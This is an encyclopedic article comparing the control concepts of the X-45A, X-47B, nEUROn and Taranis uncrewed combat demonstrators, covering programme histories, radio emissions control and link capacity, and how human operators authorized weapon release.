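# Control Concepts of the Stealth Uncrewed Combat Demonstrators Taranis, nEUROn, X-47B and X-45

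## The four programmes and the terms used to describe their control

An uncrewed combat aircraft has no pilot aboard and is designed from the start to carry weapons. Older sources call it a UCAV (unmanned combat air vehicle) or a UCAS (unmanned combat air system). Between 2002 and 2015, American, British and French-led European teams flew four jet-powered examples: Boeing's X-45A, Northrop Grumman's X-47B, the nEUROn of a six-country group led by the French company Dassault Aviation, and Taranis, from the British company BAE Systems. All four were tailless and shaped to return little radar energy, a property known as low observability or stealth. They were demonstrators, funded to test technology rather than to enter service.

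Ground crews supervised the aircraft in all four programmes by radio. This works against stealth, because a transmission can reveal an aircraft that radar would struggle to find. Supervision by radio also makes it important to know how much each aircraft could do alone and whose approval it needed before releasing a weapon.

| | X-45A | X-47B | nEUROn | Taranis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | DARPA and the US Air Force, later with the US Navy | US Navy | French procurement agency (DGA), with Italy, Sweden, Spain, Greece and Switzerland | UK Ministry of Defence and British industry |
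| Builder | Boeing | Northrop Grumman | Dassault Aviation and partners | BAE Systems and partners |
| Years flown | 2002–2005 | 2011–2015 | 2012 onward | 2013 to at least early 2014 |
| Size | 5.5 t | 18.9 m wingspan, 20 t at takeoff | 12.5 m wingspan, about 7 t at takeoff | Similar to a Hawk jet trainer; reportedly about 8 t |
| Weapon bay | Two, internal | Two, internal | Internal | Reportedly two, internal |
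| Weapon dropped? | Yes, inert bombs in 2004 | None on record | Yes, a 250 kg bomb in 2015 | None on record |
| Meant to prove | That uncrewed aircraft could attack air defences | That a tailless uncrewed jet could operate from an aircraft carrier | Stealth, detection of ground targets and release from an internal bay | That Britain could build a stealthy, long-range uncrewed strike aircraft |

The X-45A's weight comes from the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Boeing X-45A J-UCAS*, and the X-47B's dimensions come from Northrop Grumman's data sheet *X-47B UCAS* (2015). The Ministry of Defence gives only the comparison with the Hawk for Taranis. The 8-tonne figure and the two bays come from *BAE Systems Taranis* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a copy of a Wikipedia article, so both are best treated as unconfirmed.

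### How two American programmes became one

The American aircraft grew out of studies that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, carried out from 1994 to 1996 on small, cheap uncrewed attack aircraft that a commander could accept losing. In March 1999 Boeing won a DARPA and Air Force contest to build the X-45A, as FlightGlobal reported in 2004. The Air Force's priority was suppression of enemy air defences, which means attacking or disabling radars and surface-to-air missiles so that other aircraft can pass. A DARPA official said in a 2004 briefing that the Air Force had planned to store the aircraft in shipping containers, train the crews entirely by simulation, and send the containers abroad only for high-threat wars, perhaps twice in ten or twenty years.

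The Navy had started its own research with DARPA in 1999 and wanted a different kind of aircraft. *History of the Navy UCLASS Program Requirements*, a Congressional Research Service paper (Gertler, 2015), describes one that would slip into protected airspace and find targets for crewed aircraft to attack. Containers did not suit a carrier, where anything that takes up deck space has to be useful every day. Northrop Grumman built a small demonstrator for this role, the X-47A, at its own expense and flew it in February 2003.

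By then the Office of the Secretary of Defense had ordered the services to merge their efforts, in a memorandum of 31 December 2002. DARPA launched the joint programme in April 2003, and a joint office opened that October under the name Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems, or J-UCAS. The US Government Accountability Office's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2006) describes a $5 billion plan under which each of the two companies would build three new, larger aircraft, an operational assessment would begin in 2007, and the services would decide in 2010 whether to buy. Both designs would use a common operating system, a single body of software for mission planning, communications and the crew's controls. GAO expected this system to let groups of aircraft coordinate their flying and "function autonomously (without human input)".

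The X-45 variant letters cause confusion. Boeing built two X-45As, and the type flew from 22 May 2002 to August 2005. The X-45B was a somewhat larger design, planned to enter service in 2008, and Boeing had a $460 million contract extension to build it. DARPA told the company to drop it when the joint programme began, so it never flew. Its replacement, the X-45C, was three times the X-45A's weight. In August 2005 Boeing still expected to begin flight tests of the X-45C in 2007, according to a company release (Boeing, 2005), but the Pentagon cancelled it early in 2006. Boeing then paid for an almost identical flying wing itself, named it Phantom Ray and flew it on 27 April 2011 (AIN, *Boeing Phantom Ray UAV Makes First Flight*, 2011).

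Any test result for "the X-45" therefore comes from the X-45A, while the often-repeated combat radius of 1,200 nautical miles is for the X-45C, which existed mostly on paper. Sources sometimes confuse the two. For example, the Air Force museum credits the X-45A with a maximum payload of 4,500 pounds, which is the figure Boeing and DARPA gave for the X-45C and looks implausible for an aircraft weighing 12,190 pounds.

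### The end of J-UCAS and the Navy's X-47B

J-UCAS lasted a little over two years as a joint programme. In December 2004 the Office of the Secretary of Defense cut $1.1 billion from its planned funding and moved the lead from DARPA to the Air Force, which delayed the programme by about 19 months. The Quadrennial Defense Review, the Pentagon's four-yearly strategy exercise, then recommended ending it. The U.S. Air Force budget document *Joint Unmanned Combat Air System (J-UCAS)* (February 2006) gives as the reason that the programme "does not directly deliver a combat capability". The Air Force turned to a new long-range strike aircraft. About $1.83 billion in planned spending for 2007 to 2011 moved to the Navy, which took on a carrier demonstration.

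GAO called this a restructuring, while the Air Force called it a termination. Both descriptions fit, since the joint programme and Boeing's half of the hardware ended but Northrop Grumman's X-47B continued with a narrower brief. Michael Francis, who ran J-UCAS for DARPA, had told FlightGlobal in 2004 that the X-45C was "not great for carrier demonstrations" and that the X-47B did not meet all the goals for low observability. Because the remaining programme was about operating from carriers, only the X-45C's weakness was disqualifying.

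In August 2007 the Navy awarded Northrop Grumman a contract for two aircraft under the Unmanned Combat Air System Demonstration (UCAS-D). The Navy's slide presentation *The Future of Naval Unmanned Aviation* describes the system as not intended for operational use. The first X-47B flew on 4 February 2011. According to the *UCAS demo timeline* from NAVAIR, the Navy's aviation procurement command, the aircraft made its first catapult launch from a carrier at sea on 14 May 2013 and its first arrested landing on 10 July. It later refuelled in flight. Northrop Grumman's list of the aircraft's firsts does not include a weapon release. The company described the aircraft's stealth only as "low-observable relevant", so the X-47B is weak evidence about how a fully stealthy aircraft would manage its radio. Connor's *Chronicle of the Salty Dogs* records that the Navy retired both aircraft in April 2015.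 The Navy had spent more than $1.4 billion on the demonstration.

### nEUROn and Taranis

France launched nEUROn in 2003, partly to maintain skills and provide work for design offices, which Dassault Aviation's press background paper *nEUROn* (2012) lists among the challenges facing the European combat aircraft industry over the next twenty years. The French procurement agency, the DGA, acted as the single customer and Dassault as the single prime contractor, with about half the work going to partners in Italy, Sweden, Spain, Greece and Switzerland. Dassault stated that the aircraft would prove technical solutions and not perform military missions. Its list of technical challenges included "the place of the human factor within the mission loop", so the division of labour between aircraft and crew was a subject of the research.

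nEUROn first flew on 1 December 2012 from Istres, in southern France. It released a 250 kg bomb over Sweden on 2 September 2015, according to Dassault Aviation's *Programme Milestones*. The planned tests ended that month with the 123rd flight, according to DefenceTalk's *Another World First for the nEUROn UAV*. The DGA continued to use the aircraft, including in trials with the carrier *Charles de Gaulle*, and it has now flown more than 170 times.

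Taranis was a national project, and a more secretive one. It was unveiled in July 2010, when the UK Ministry of Defence's *New Taranis combat aircraft thunders into view* gave 2011 as the date for flight trials, but they began two years late. The ministry's *First flight trials of Taranis aircraft* (2014) reports a 15-minute first flight on 10 August 2013 from an unnamed test range, and a cost of £185 million shared by government and industry. FlightGlobal (2014) reported a second series of flights between late 2013 and early 2014. 50SkyShades' *Taranis to enter third testing phase* reported that a third phase was in preparation, but the officer who announced it did not say what it would test.

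### Three questions about control

Descriptions of how people control such an aircraft tend to mix up what the aircraft does by itself, what passes over the operator link, and who authorizes weapon release. These can vary independently. For example, an aircraft that flies itself from takeoff to landing may still be unable to attack without contacting its operators.

The functions an aircraft performs by itself can be automatic or autonomous. An automatic function follows a rule fixed beforehand, so an engineer who knows the inputs can predict the result. An autonomous function selects a course of action in circumstances that the planners did not lay out in advance. *nEUROn* (Louis, Marchetto and colleagues, 2014), a conference presentation by engineers from the companies that built the aircraft, describes both kinds. nEUROn could follow a flight plan with a set time for each point along the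 route, which is automatic. If people at the ground station sent word of a new target or threat, the onboard software could also plan a new route in flight, which is autonomous.

The line between "automatic" and "autonomous" is not sharp. Route-planning software also follows rules, only more of them, and engineers and press offices use both words loosely. Louis and colleagues list holding patterns under "autonomy", though circling in a preset pattern is one of the most automatic kinds of flying. When the British ministry unveiled Taranis, it spoke of "the first ever autonomous, stealth" combat aircraft and promised in the next sentence that crews on the ground would control any such system in service at all times. The US Navy reported that the X-47B performed its carrier operations "autonomously while being directed by a mission operator". Neither statement contradicts itself if "autonomous"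 refers to the flying, but a reader can infer almost nothing about weapons from the word alone.

The operator link is the two-way radio connection between the aircraft and the people controlling it. Commands, clearances and new information go up, while the aircraft's position, condition and sensor images come down. The amount of data the link carries depends on the task. nEUROn's operators had no stick or throttle and could direct the aircraft with broad instructions, such as a speed or a track, which need little data. Sending a picture of a possible target for a person to examine needs much more, and it makes the aircraft transmit when its operators might prefer radio silence.

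Release authorization is a person's decision that the aircraft may use a weapon against a given target, and it is separate from the act of release. DARPA's *J-UCAS X-45A Destroys Target* (2004) describes how an X-45A dropped a guided bomb in April 2004. The operator authorized the release, and the aircraft then opened its bay and released the bomb once it had determined that it was in range. A person can also give prior consent, which authorizes an attack before the aircraft meets the target, within set limits on place, time or type of target. Prior consent depends far less on the radio than approval on the spot.

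A person "in the loop" must approve each attack before it can happen. On nEUROn, an operator had to confirm the target and authorize firing. A person "on the loop" watches and can intervene, but the system carries on if they do nothing. nEUROn's operators were in that position while the aircraft flew its planned route, since they could change the plan but did not have to approve each turn. The same two people could thus be on the loop for navigation and in the loop for weapons during a single flight. In an on-the-loop attack, the bomb would fall unless an operator objected in time, and an operator whose radio had failed could not object. DARPA described a person in the loop for weapons on the X-45A, as did the nEUROn engineers for their aircraft and BAE for Taranis, in a leaflet issued before it flew (BAE Systems).

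### Limits of the evidence

Most public information about these aircraft comes from the organisations that paid for them or built them. Company releases announce successes, so Boeing's account of the last X-45A mission is useful for its sequence of events but is unlikely to dwell on software faults or on how often the pilot had to step in. The nEUROn presentation is more technical, but it dates from 2014, before the weapon release and full mission trials, so its description of target approval reflects the design rather than test results.

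Ministerial statements have a different weakness, since ministers tend to answer questions with policy. In April 2014 the British MP Tom Watson asked whether anyone had tested Taranis's ability to identify or strike targets autonomously. The minister, Philip Dunne, withheld the trial locations on national security grounds and said the ministry had no plans for weapons that operate without human control, but he did not say what the trials had covered (UKPOL, *Tom Watson*, 2014). That December the UK Ministry of Defence (2014) confirmed, in response to a freedom-of-information request, that it had tested automatic detection of potential targets in flight and in the laboratory.

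Official records also differ on small points. The Air Force's budget document dates the X-45A's guided bomb drop to March 2004, but DARPA announced it on 19 April, the day after it happened. The Air Force probably confused it with the unguided drop that Boeing (2004) reported in March. The same document gives the total as 63 test flights, but Boeing numbered the last two 63 and 64.

Secrecy is the larger problem, and it is worst for Taranis. BAE's Chris Garside would not give AIN (2014) the number of flights or the hours flown, and he refused to discuss weapons. AIN understood that the Taranis programme included no weapons drop, and it found the nEUROn officials much more forthcoming. Gertler, writing for Congress, cautioned that his history used open sources and might not match the Pentagon's acquisition documents in every detail.

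## Emissions control and radio links as design goals

Emissions control means limiting an aircraft's own radio and radar transmissions so that an enemy cannot use them to detect or locate it. The radios on these aircraft mattered because shaping and coatings reduce the echo that an enemy radar receives but do not hide the aircraft's own transmissions, which an enemy can detect by listening.

### Why a low radar signature does not hide a transmitter

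A radar sends out energy and waits for some of it to come back. The energy spreads out on the way to the target, so its strength falls with the square of the distance, and the echo spreads out again on the way back. The power that returns to the radar is

$$P_{\text{echo}} = \frac{\sigma\,A\,P\,G}{16\pi^2 R^4}$$

where $P$ is the radar's power, $G$ describes how tightly its antenna concentrates the outgoing energy, $A$ is the area over which the antenna effectively collects the echo and $R$ is the distance. The target enters only through $\sigma$, its radar cross-section, which is the size it appears to have on radar. The radar detects the target once $P_{\text{echo}}$ reaches the weakest signal its receiver can pick out, so its maximum range varies with the fourth root of $\sigma$.

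A receiver that listens for the aircraft's own transmissions has an easier job, because the signal makes the trip only once. The maximum range at which it can intercept them is

$$R_{\text{intercept}} = \frac{\lambda}{4\pi}\sqrt{\frac{P\,G_r}{S_{\min}}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the signal, $P$ is now the power that the aircraft radiates in the listener's direction, counting the effect of its antenna, $G_r$ describes the listener's antenna, and $S_{\min}$ is the weakest signal the listener can detect. This range varies with the square root of $P$, and $\sigma$ does not appear at all.

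A 16-fold cut in radar cross-section halves the range at which a radar can detect the aircraft, but does not change the range at which a listener can intercept its transmissions. Cutting the power radiated towards the listener 16-fold reduces that intercept range to a quarter, with no effect on radar detection.

*The Radar Range Equation*, a reading for the US Air Force Academy (USAFA) course *Electromagnetic Warfare & Survivability* (2026), gives a larger example. A powerful fire-control radar detects a target with a radar cross-section of one square metre at about 472 km. Cutting the cross-section a thousandfold reduces that range to about 84 km.

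This stealthier aircraft might also carry a high-capacity radio. Ghashghai (2004), in *Communications Networks to Support Integrated Intelligence, Surveillance, Reconnaissance, and Strike Operations*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, gives an effective power of 10 kilowatts for the main beam of an antenna like the one on the Global Hawk reconnaissance drone, and a sensitivity of about a tenth of a picowatt for the best listening receivers of the time. At 15 GHz, the formula above gives an intercept range of about 500 km for a listener inside the beam, even with a simple antenna. In practice the curvature of the Earth would usually limit the range first, to a few hundred kilometres for an aircraft at altitude according to USAFA's *From Radar to EW*. These combined figures are only illustrative, but the radio would reveal the aircraft well before the radar detected it.

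Most receivers trying to detect the aircraft will be outside the main beam, but every antenna also leaks some energy in other directions, through sidelobes. If the sidelobes are 25 decibels weaker than the main beam, a factor of about 316, the same receiver could detect the aircraft only within about 28 km. Ghashghai estimated that an antenna of 256 elements could carry 10 megabits a second over 250 km, but that suppressing its sidelobes by 25 decibels while keeping a beam 20 degrees wide would take 512. The beam also has to stay off the ground, where she assumed the receivers would be. She found the approach useful mainly for aircraft at 12 km and above. J-UCAS managers planned to fly at 35,000 to 40,000 feet (about 10.7 to 12.2 km), which is at the lower edge of that range.

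The other remedies concern when and how the crew transmits. USAFA's *Electromagnetic Protect* recommends relying on passive sensors, delaying any transmission until the last moment and using no more power than the task needs. Engineers can also spread a signal across a wide band of frequencies, so it looks like noise to anyone without the code. Short messages are also harder to detect, because a listener has less time to add up a weak signal. In one of Ghashghai's cases, a receiver listening for ten seconds can detect a signal about 30 times weaker than the weakest it could detect in a hundredth of a second. By the square-root relation, a listener would have to be five or six times closer to catch the short message at the same power. This is the argument for burst transmission, in which the aircraft sends its data in one short message instead of a continuous stream.

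### The 1998 requirements

DARPA and the Air Force set out what they wanted from the aircraft that led to the X-45 in their *System Capability Document*, last updated in March 1998, a year before Boeing won the contest. The document describes a notional operational aircraft for the period after 2010. The demonstrator was only meant to mature the critical technologies, so the document's requirements are not specifications for the X-45A itself.

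In American defence contracting, "shall" normally marks a binding requirement, "should" a goal and "desired" a wish.

| Subject | Wording | What DARPA and the Air Force wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic emissions | Desired | Fewer or better-hidden emissions, to make detection, tracking and attack less likely |
| Antennas and other apertures | Shall | Low observable, consistent with the mission and support plans |
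| All communications | Shall | Robust and secure |
| Bandwidth | Desired | As little as an effective mission allows |
| Narrowband link | Should | The minimum needed to keep the mission going, by direct radio and by satellite |
| Wideband links, direct and beyond line of sight | Should | Full mission functionality |
| Air traffic control | Shall | Communication under civil and military rules |

The government required antennas that would not show up on radar, but it only requested that the aircraft limit its electronic emissions. Under the broad emissions clause, the aircraft should "eliminate, reduce, mask, or diffuse any or all electronic emissions", but the clause sets no level and names no method. The clause on radar signature also uses "should". Even the "shall" clauses were less firm than they look, since bidders could trade most of the specifications against one another to find an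 affordable design.

A link described as "secure" is usually one that an enemy cannot read or take over, but the enemy can still detect an encrypted signal and work out where it came from.

The narrowband clause requires a two-way link with enough capacity in each direction for safe flight and for acknowledging messages. An aircraft has to transmit to acknowledge a message, so even this minimum link would involve some radio emissions. The split between narrowband and wideband links also implies that the aircraft would sometimes have to operate with much less than full contact. DARPA and the Air Force wanted onboard software to handle such periods, although they still required a person to authorize any lethal act.

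### What the J-UCAS managers told industry

The problem was still open six years later, when the J-UCAS managers described their programme to companies and researchers at DARPA's 2004 technology conference and asked for help. Francis (2004), the programme's director, said that the "soul" of the system lay in its command and control, sensors and weapons more than in the aircraft. Captain Ralph Alderson, who ran the X-45 side for DARPA, listed the remaining challenges, including communications with a low probability of detection, low-observable apertures for sensors and radios, and high-capacity links beyond line of sight that would not overwhelm the existing infrastructure.

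Lieutenant Colonel Paul Waugh, his counterpart for the X-47, said in *Challenges & Opportunities* that the links would never be perfect and would always involve some delay, so every part of the system needed some autonomy. He also wanted to send less data. If software on the aircraft could recognise likely targets, it could send only the relevant parts of the picture in high resolution. He hoped that operators would eventually give broad orders, such as to watch a district, to several aircraft at once. His team had worked on having one operator control up to four.

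Waugh argued for autonomy because of delay and limited capacity, and did not mention the danger of an enemy detecting the aircraft's radio transmissions. Francis gave similar reasons in two interviews. He told Military & Aerospace Electronics for *Shepherding J-UCAS* (2004) that the aircraft would need autonomy for long-distance flights and wherever combat conditions interfered with communications. In *Unmanned Combat Aircraft Program Takes Off*, an article from AFCEA, an American association for military communications specialists, he compared bandwidth to diamonds and said that the aircraft must process as much data as possible before sending it. He expected computers small enough to make this much easier within four to eight years. Emissions control would have been another good reason for autonomy, but in public these managers mostly cited scarce bandwidth, delay and jamming.

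Francis also sounded more relaxed than Waugh. Because the aircraft would be so autonomous, he told Military & Aerospace Electronics, the minimum communications between aircraft and crew "appear readily achievable". He said a secure satellite link would counter jamming and keep the system under control "at all times". A satellite link has one advantage for a stealthy aircraft, since its main beam points upwards, away from listeners on the ground. But constant control and radio silence are different goals, and he did not explain how the programme would choose between them.

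### How much data an approval needs

A rough calculation shows why the managers worried about pictures in particular. The figures are illustrative and do not come from the specification of any of the four aircraft. An infrared image of 640 by 512 pixels, with 8 bits per pixel, is about 2.6 megabits, or 0.26 megabits if compressed tenfold.

The 64 kilobits a second in the table represents a modest narrowband link. Ghashghai gives about 200 kilobits a second for Link 16, the standard NATO tactical network. The Common Data Link, an American system for reconnaissance aircraft, drops to 10 megabits a second under jamming. The large radar image, a frame of 37 million pixels, also comes from Ghashghai.

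| What the link carries | 64 kb/s | 200 kb/s | 10 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short command or approval (1,000 bits) | 0.02 s | 0.005 s | 0.0001 s |
| One camera image, compressed tenfold | 4 s | 1.3 s | 0.03 s |
| One camera image, uncompressed | 41 s | 13 s | 0.3 s |
| Large radar image, uncompressed | 77 min | 25 min | 30 s |

The approval is a tiny message from the ground, which the aircraft can receive without transmitting anything. The picture a person uses to decide is hundreds of times larger, and the aircraft has to transmit it. For a stealthy aircraft, the main drawback of requesting approval is therefore having to send that picture.

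Tenfold compression may be optimistic. Ghashghai cites a factor of about eight for the video standard of the time, and she left compression out of her main analysis because identifying a target precisely requires a high-quality image. The alternative is to crop the image. If onboard software cut out a patch of 64 by 64 pixels around a suspected target, sending it uncompressed would take half a second at 64 kilobits a second. The operator would then see only what the software had picked out, so the software would do part of the search for targets.

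A faster link shortens a transmission but needs more radiated power. With the same antennas and the same energy for each bit, sending a message at 10 megabits a second instead of 64 kilobits a second takes about 156 times as much power for about 1/156 of the time. A listener is less likely to be tuned to the right band and pointing the right way during the shorter transmission, but this does not necessarily shorten the distance at which a ready listener could detect it.

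### The antennas and links on record

*Taranis Flight Test Details Described* (AINonline, 2016), a report of a talk by three BAE Systems staff to the Royal Aeronautical Society, gives the fullest public account of the antennas on any of these aircraft. In the first phase of testing, Taranis flew with protruding blade antennas and a long airspeed boom, which are normal on a new aircraft but reflect radar. The team gradually replaced the blades with conformal antennas, which follow the surface of the aircraft, and finished in time for the second phase. The early flights therefore tested flight safety, on an aircraft not yet in its stealthy form.

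Cobham and QinetiQ, two British defence companies, contributed to the communications system. AINonline gives no frequencies or data rates. The link to the ground station was line-of-sight, and the testers had to plan for manoeuvres in which the aircraft's own body would block the signal. They flew the aircraft at the Woomera range in Australia, where the benign radio environment made the tests safer but meant they provided little evidence about how the link would cope with jamming or an enemy listening in.

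More is public about the link on nEUROn, which the French electronics company Thales developed. It works in the Ku band, at roughly 12 to 18 GHz, and in V/UHF, the much lower frequencies that military aircraft commonly use for voice radio. It carries commands to the aircraft and sends back images and video from its sensors. According to Airforce Technology's *nEUROn UCAV*, the high-rate link follows a NATO standard and carries both commands and sensor data, while a separate low-rate link uses a different frequency band to safeguard the data. The pairing resembles the wideband and narrowband links in the 1998 American document, although the two programmes were separate.

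The choice of bands also affects how easy the aircraft's transmissions are to detect. At Ku-band frequencies the wavelength is about two centimetres, so a fairly small antenna can form a narrow beam. At V/UHF the wavelength is closer to a metre, and an antenna that fits on an aircraft of nEUROn's size spreads its energy widely. The low-rate link can make up for this by transmitting at low power.

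FlightGlobal reported that Thales derived the nEUROn link from one it had built for a reconnaissance pod on French fighters. A company vice-president said that the pod's link could exceed 100 megabits a second, which is enough to send the compressed image above in under three milliseconds. Thales has not said that nEUROn's version matched that speed. The pod was for stand-off reconnaissance, photographing targets from a safe distance, so its designers had less reason to hide the transmission. Thales describes the nEUROn system as "secured" but does not say whether it was hard to detect.

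### Which aircraft met the full signature goals

Neither of the American aircraft that flew did so. Alderson told the 2004 conference that Boeing had designed the X-45A "strictly as a demonstrator", with its electronics on a pallet in the bomb bay, and that it would mostly be used to develop software. AFCEA's *Combat-Survivable Unmanned Aircraft Take Flight* reported that signature-reducing treatments were due to appear on its successor, the X-45B, which implies that the X-45A lacked them. Boeing's Michael Heinz avoided the word "stealth" even for the X-45B and spoke of low-observable technology. Neither the X-45B nor the still stealthier X-45C ever flew. The X-47B did, but it fell short of some low-observability goals, as Francis had acknowledged to FlightGlobal.

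The two European aircraft came closer to what an operational design would need. Taranis had low-observable antennas and flush air-data sensors by the second phase of testing, and Dassault Aviation says the nEUROn flights provided vital data on "high stealth". Neither BAE Systems nor Dassault has published its aircraft's radar cross-section or any measurement of the range at which its radio transmissions could be detected.

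## X-45A: onboard planning with a pilot's consent to attack

In 1998 DARPA and the Air Force wrote in the *System Capability Document* that all lethal operations "shall require prior human authorization", but that with prior consent the aircraft should be able to defend itself and engage pop-up threats autonomously. A pop-up threat is an air defence system that appears during the flight and was not in the mission plan. The document uses "shall" for human authorization but only "should" for the ability to engage pop-up threats.

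The two agencies did not explain what the prior consent had to cover. It could mean consent to attack a named target or a whole class of targets in an area.

### Consent to a target or to a class of targets

On the narrow reading, a person consents to an attack on one particular target. A sensor locates a missile radar, a crew member agrees that it is hostile and worth attacking, and the aircraft handles the approach and the release. The consent is "prior" only because it comes before the bomb falls, perhaps by a minute or less.

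On the broad reading, a commander might, before takeoff, authorize attacks on any radar of a certain type that starts transmitting inside a 30-mile square during the next two hours. The aircraft could then attack a radar that no person had examined. Software would identify the target, and the aircraft would not need its radio at the moment of attack.

The wording of the sentence favours the broad reading. The word "but" signals an exception or at least a contrast, and the narrow reading has neither, since an attack that a person has just approved already satisfies the first half of the sentence. Nobody knows about a pop-up threat before the flight, so before takeoff the crew can only consent to attacks on a type of threat. DARPA and the Air Force also wanted the aircraft to turn for home when its options went beyond "pre-authorized parameters", which suggests that they expected crews to set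 limits in advance.

Other clauses fit the narrow reading better. Sensors on and off the aircraft had to give the control team targeting information "consistent with weapons authorization for manned platforms". The control station was also meant to let the team re-target the weapon system up to the moment of release. A crew that studies each target and can switch to another until release is supervising individual attacks. According to FAS's *X-45 Unmanned Combat Air Vehicle (UCAV)*, the programme aimed to have controllers make "the critical decisions to use or refrain from using force", but also to have the aircraft engage several targets in one mission "under minimal human supervision".

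The re-targeting clause does not rule out consent to a class of targets, because a crew could give a general authorization and still hold the power to redirect the aircraft. It does require a working operator link just before release, when a stealthy aircraft has the most reason to limit its transmissions. The clause stops applying at release, so it would give the crew no further say over a bomb that steers itself to fixed GPS coordinates.

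DARPA and the Air Force probably wanted both kinds of consent to be available. They required the control station to support "variable levels of autonomy", and they hoped that the team could reassign tasks between people, the station and the aircraft at any time during the mission. If so, commanders could change how much a single consent covered from one war, or one phase of a war, to the next. These were requirements for a future operational aircraft, and the X-45A tests used only part of this range of autonomy.

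### Moving decisions from the ground station to the aircraft

Boeing wrote the X-45A's software in numbered blocks, each adding to the aircraft's tasks. In 2003 Colonel Earl Wyatt, DARPA's programme manager, and Boeing's Michael Heinz described five blocks to AFCEA, four of which the programme flew.

| Block | Plan in 2003 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prove the aircraft's flying qualities; let it adjust after a fault and at least return to base | Complete by February 2003, after 16 flights and nearly 13 flight hours |
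| 2 | Two aircraft fly cooperatively and exchange information | November 2003 to August 2004; included both bomb drops |
| 3 | Some of the operator's decisions move to the aircraft | October 2004 to February 2005 |
| 4 | Aircraft cooperate and adapt as a group | May to August 2005 |
| 5 | Wyatt: transfer the proven software to the X-45B. Heinz: operate alongside crewed aircraft | Never flown as a block; the X-45B was cancelled in 2003 |

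Heinz called the plan a progression "from autonomous operations to adaptive-autonomous operations". By "autonomous" he meant that the aircraft carried out a preprogrammed mission, which most engineers would now call automatic. "Adaptive" meant that it could respond to threats and obstacles, using its own sensors or information from elsewhere, and then continue or change its mission.

Block 3 was planned as the important change for control, because the aircraft would start making choices that the operator usually made, such as planning routes. DARPA's *X-45A J-UCAS Begins Block 2 Flight Demonstrations* (2003) described a planned test in which the system would observe a new simulated radar and the mission control system would work out a path around it. In the Block 3 flight of 28 October 2004, according to Boeing (2004), the software responded to a simulated pop-up threat by defining a new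 route and "communicating it back to the pilot-operator". Once the pilot agreed, the aircraft followed the new route, then rejoined its original path and continued its attack mission.

Attacking a threat is a far more serious decision than avoiding one, and the managers treated the two differently. Lieutenant Colonel Roger Thrasher, Wyatt's deputy, told AFCEA that a human was always in command. At first, he said, the operator would know what he was aiming at, as with the munitions then in use. He expected the programme to allow more autonomy as people learned what the aircraft could and could not do, until the aircraft "operates within a set of rules of engagement".

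Thrasher's remark closely matches the two readings of the 1998 sentence. A pilot who knows what he is aiming at consents to a particular target, while an aircraft that attacks within rules of engagement, the standing orders on when and against whom a force may fight, could be acting on consent to a class of targets. Thrasher gave no date for the change and did not say whether a person would still have to approve each attack afterward.

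Other officials also combined firm statements about human control with plans that would make it harder to exercise. Francis, the J-UCAS director, told Military & Aerospace Electronics that a person had to authorize the lethal use of weapons. In March 2004, Gary Graham, deputy director of the DARPA office where J-UCAS had begun, gave the speech *Introduction to the Tactical Technology Office* on behalf of the office's director (Morrish, 2004). He promised that people would "still be in-the-loop", but he also wanted one lieutenant to manage 10 to 15 unmanned aircraft, which would consult the lieutenant only about problems that needed a higher authority. If each of 15 aircraft requested one approval every ten minutes, the lieutenant would have 40 seconds for each request and no time for anything else. The lieutenant could approve each target at that rate, but the approval might be little more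 than a formality.

A slide by Boeing's Kevin Wise in *J-UCAS Multi-ship Coordinated Flight Testing at Edwards* (Wise 2004), a briefing whose contents run to August 2005, describes a similar combination. The system's level of autonomy varied with the rules of engagement, and the operator was "always in the loop with the ability to trump any system actions". That phrase combines two kinds of control, since a person who can only overrule the system is on the loop, not in it. The flight tests are therefore better evidence than the slide of what the pilot did.

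### The weapons and the targets

The X-45A dropped two bombs, neither containing explosive. The Pentagon test office's summary, *Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems (J-UCAS)*, lists one unguided and one GPS-guided release. Every later attack on record was simulated.

| Test | Weapon | Target | The pilot's part, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March 2004 | Inert, unguided 250-pound bomb | Range near Edwards Air Force Base | Aircraft responded to "human direction" |
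| 18 April 2004 | Inert, GPS-guided 250-pound bomb | Real ground target at China Lake | Three commands before release |
| 4 February 2005 | Simulated | Two simulated air defence threats | Consented to the first attack |
| Flight 52, 2005 | No real drop reported | Simulated | "Always managed" the aircraft |
| 10 August 2005 | Simulated | Simulated radars and missile launchers | Approved the route, then authorized the attack |

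#### The radar image and the first bomb

A pilot who has to approve a target needs an image of it. In the flights of March 2004, the team sent a stored synthetic aperture radar image from the aircraft to the ground operator. This type of radar builds an image from many echoes as the aircraft moves. Boeing reported that the image arrived within the time and bandwidth limits of an operational mission. Because the image was stored, the aircraft did not have to find a target, point its radar or make the image in flight.

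The test therefore covered only the radio part of the approval process. Neither Boeing nor the Air Force published the size of the image or the speed of the link, so it is impossible to say how close the test came to the demands of sending a detailed picture of an unfamiliar area. The 1998 document had called for sensors that could search for, identify and rank several targets. In the same month as the test, DARPA's Alderson still listed "automatic target cueing and recognition" among the challenges ahead.

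The first drop mainly tested the weapon bay. *X-45A successfully releases inert weapon*, an Air Force account by Davis, describes a rehearsal on 17 March, when the aircraft carried a GPS-guided bomb without releasing it and flew the mission plan the team would use three days later. On 20 March it dropped an unguided bomb from 35,000 feet. Boeing's George Muellner said the flight showed that an autonomous combat aircraft could "respond to human direction" and release a weapon from an internal bay, but Boeing did not list the commands.

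The Air Force Flight Test Center's later history, *X-45A Joint Unmanned Combat Aerial System Performed Weapons Release Test*, says the March bomb hit within inches of a truck. That would be remarkable for an unguided bomb dropped from that height, and neither Boeing nor Davis mentioned a hit at the time. The history also places the April test at Edwards instead of China Lake, so it probably confuses the two drops.

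#### Three commands at China Lake

For the guided drop on 18 April 2004, DARPA listed the operator's commands as "Target confirmation, arm and cleared to release". The names suggest that the operator made separate decisions to confirm the target, make the weapon ready and let the aircraft drop it.

After being "cleared to release", the aircraft still had to determine that it was within range. It then performed the attack manoeuvres, opened the bay doors and ran the release sequence by itself, with the operator supervising. It released the bomb at 35,000 feet and Mach 0.67, about 440 mph, and the bomb landed within a few feet of the target.

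This was the narrowest form of prior consent, since one person approved one known target and the aircraft chose when to release the weapon. DARPA did not report how long the aircraft waited between clearance and release, or whether the operator could have withdrawn clearance during that time, though the 1998 re-targeting clause would have called for a similar ability.

DARPA also did not explain what the operator looked at before confirming the target. A GPS-guided bomb flies to a set of coordinates, and the team could have measured the target's position on the Navy range in advance. The test was good evidence that the aircraft could carry out an attack a person had authorized, but no evidence that it could find the target.

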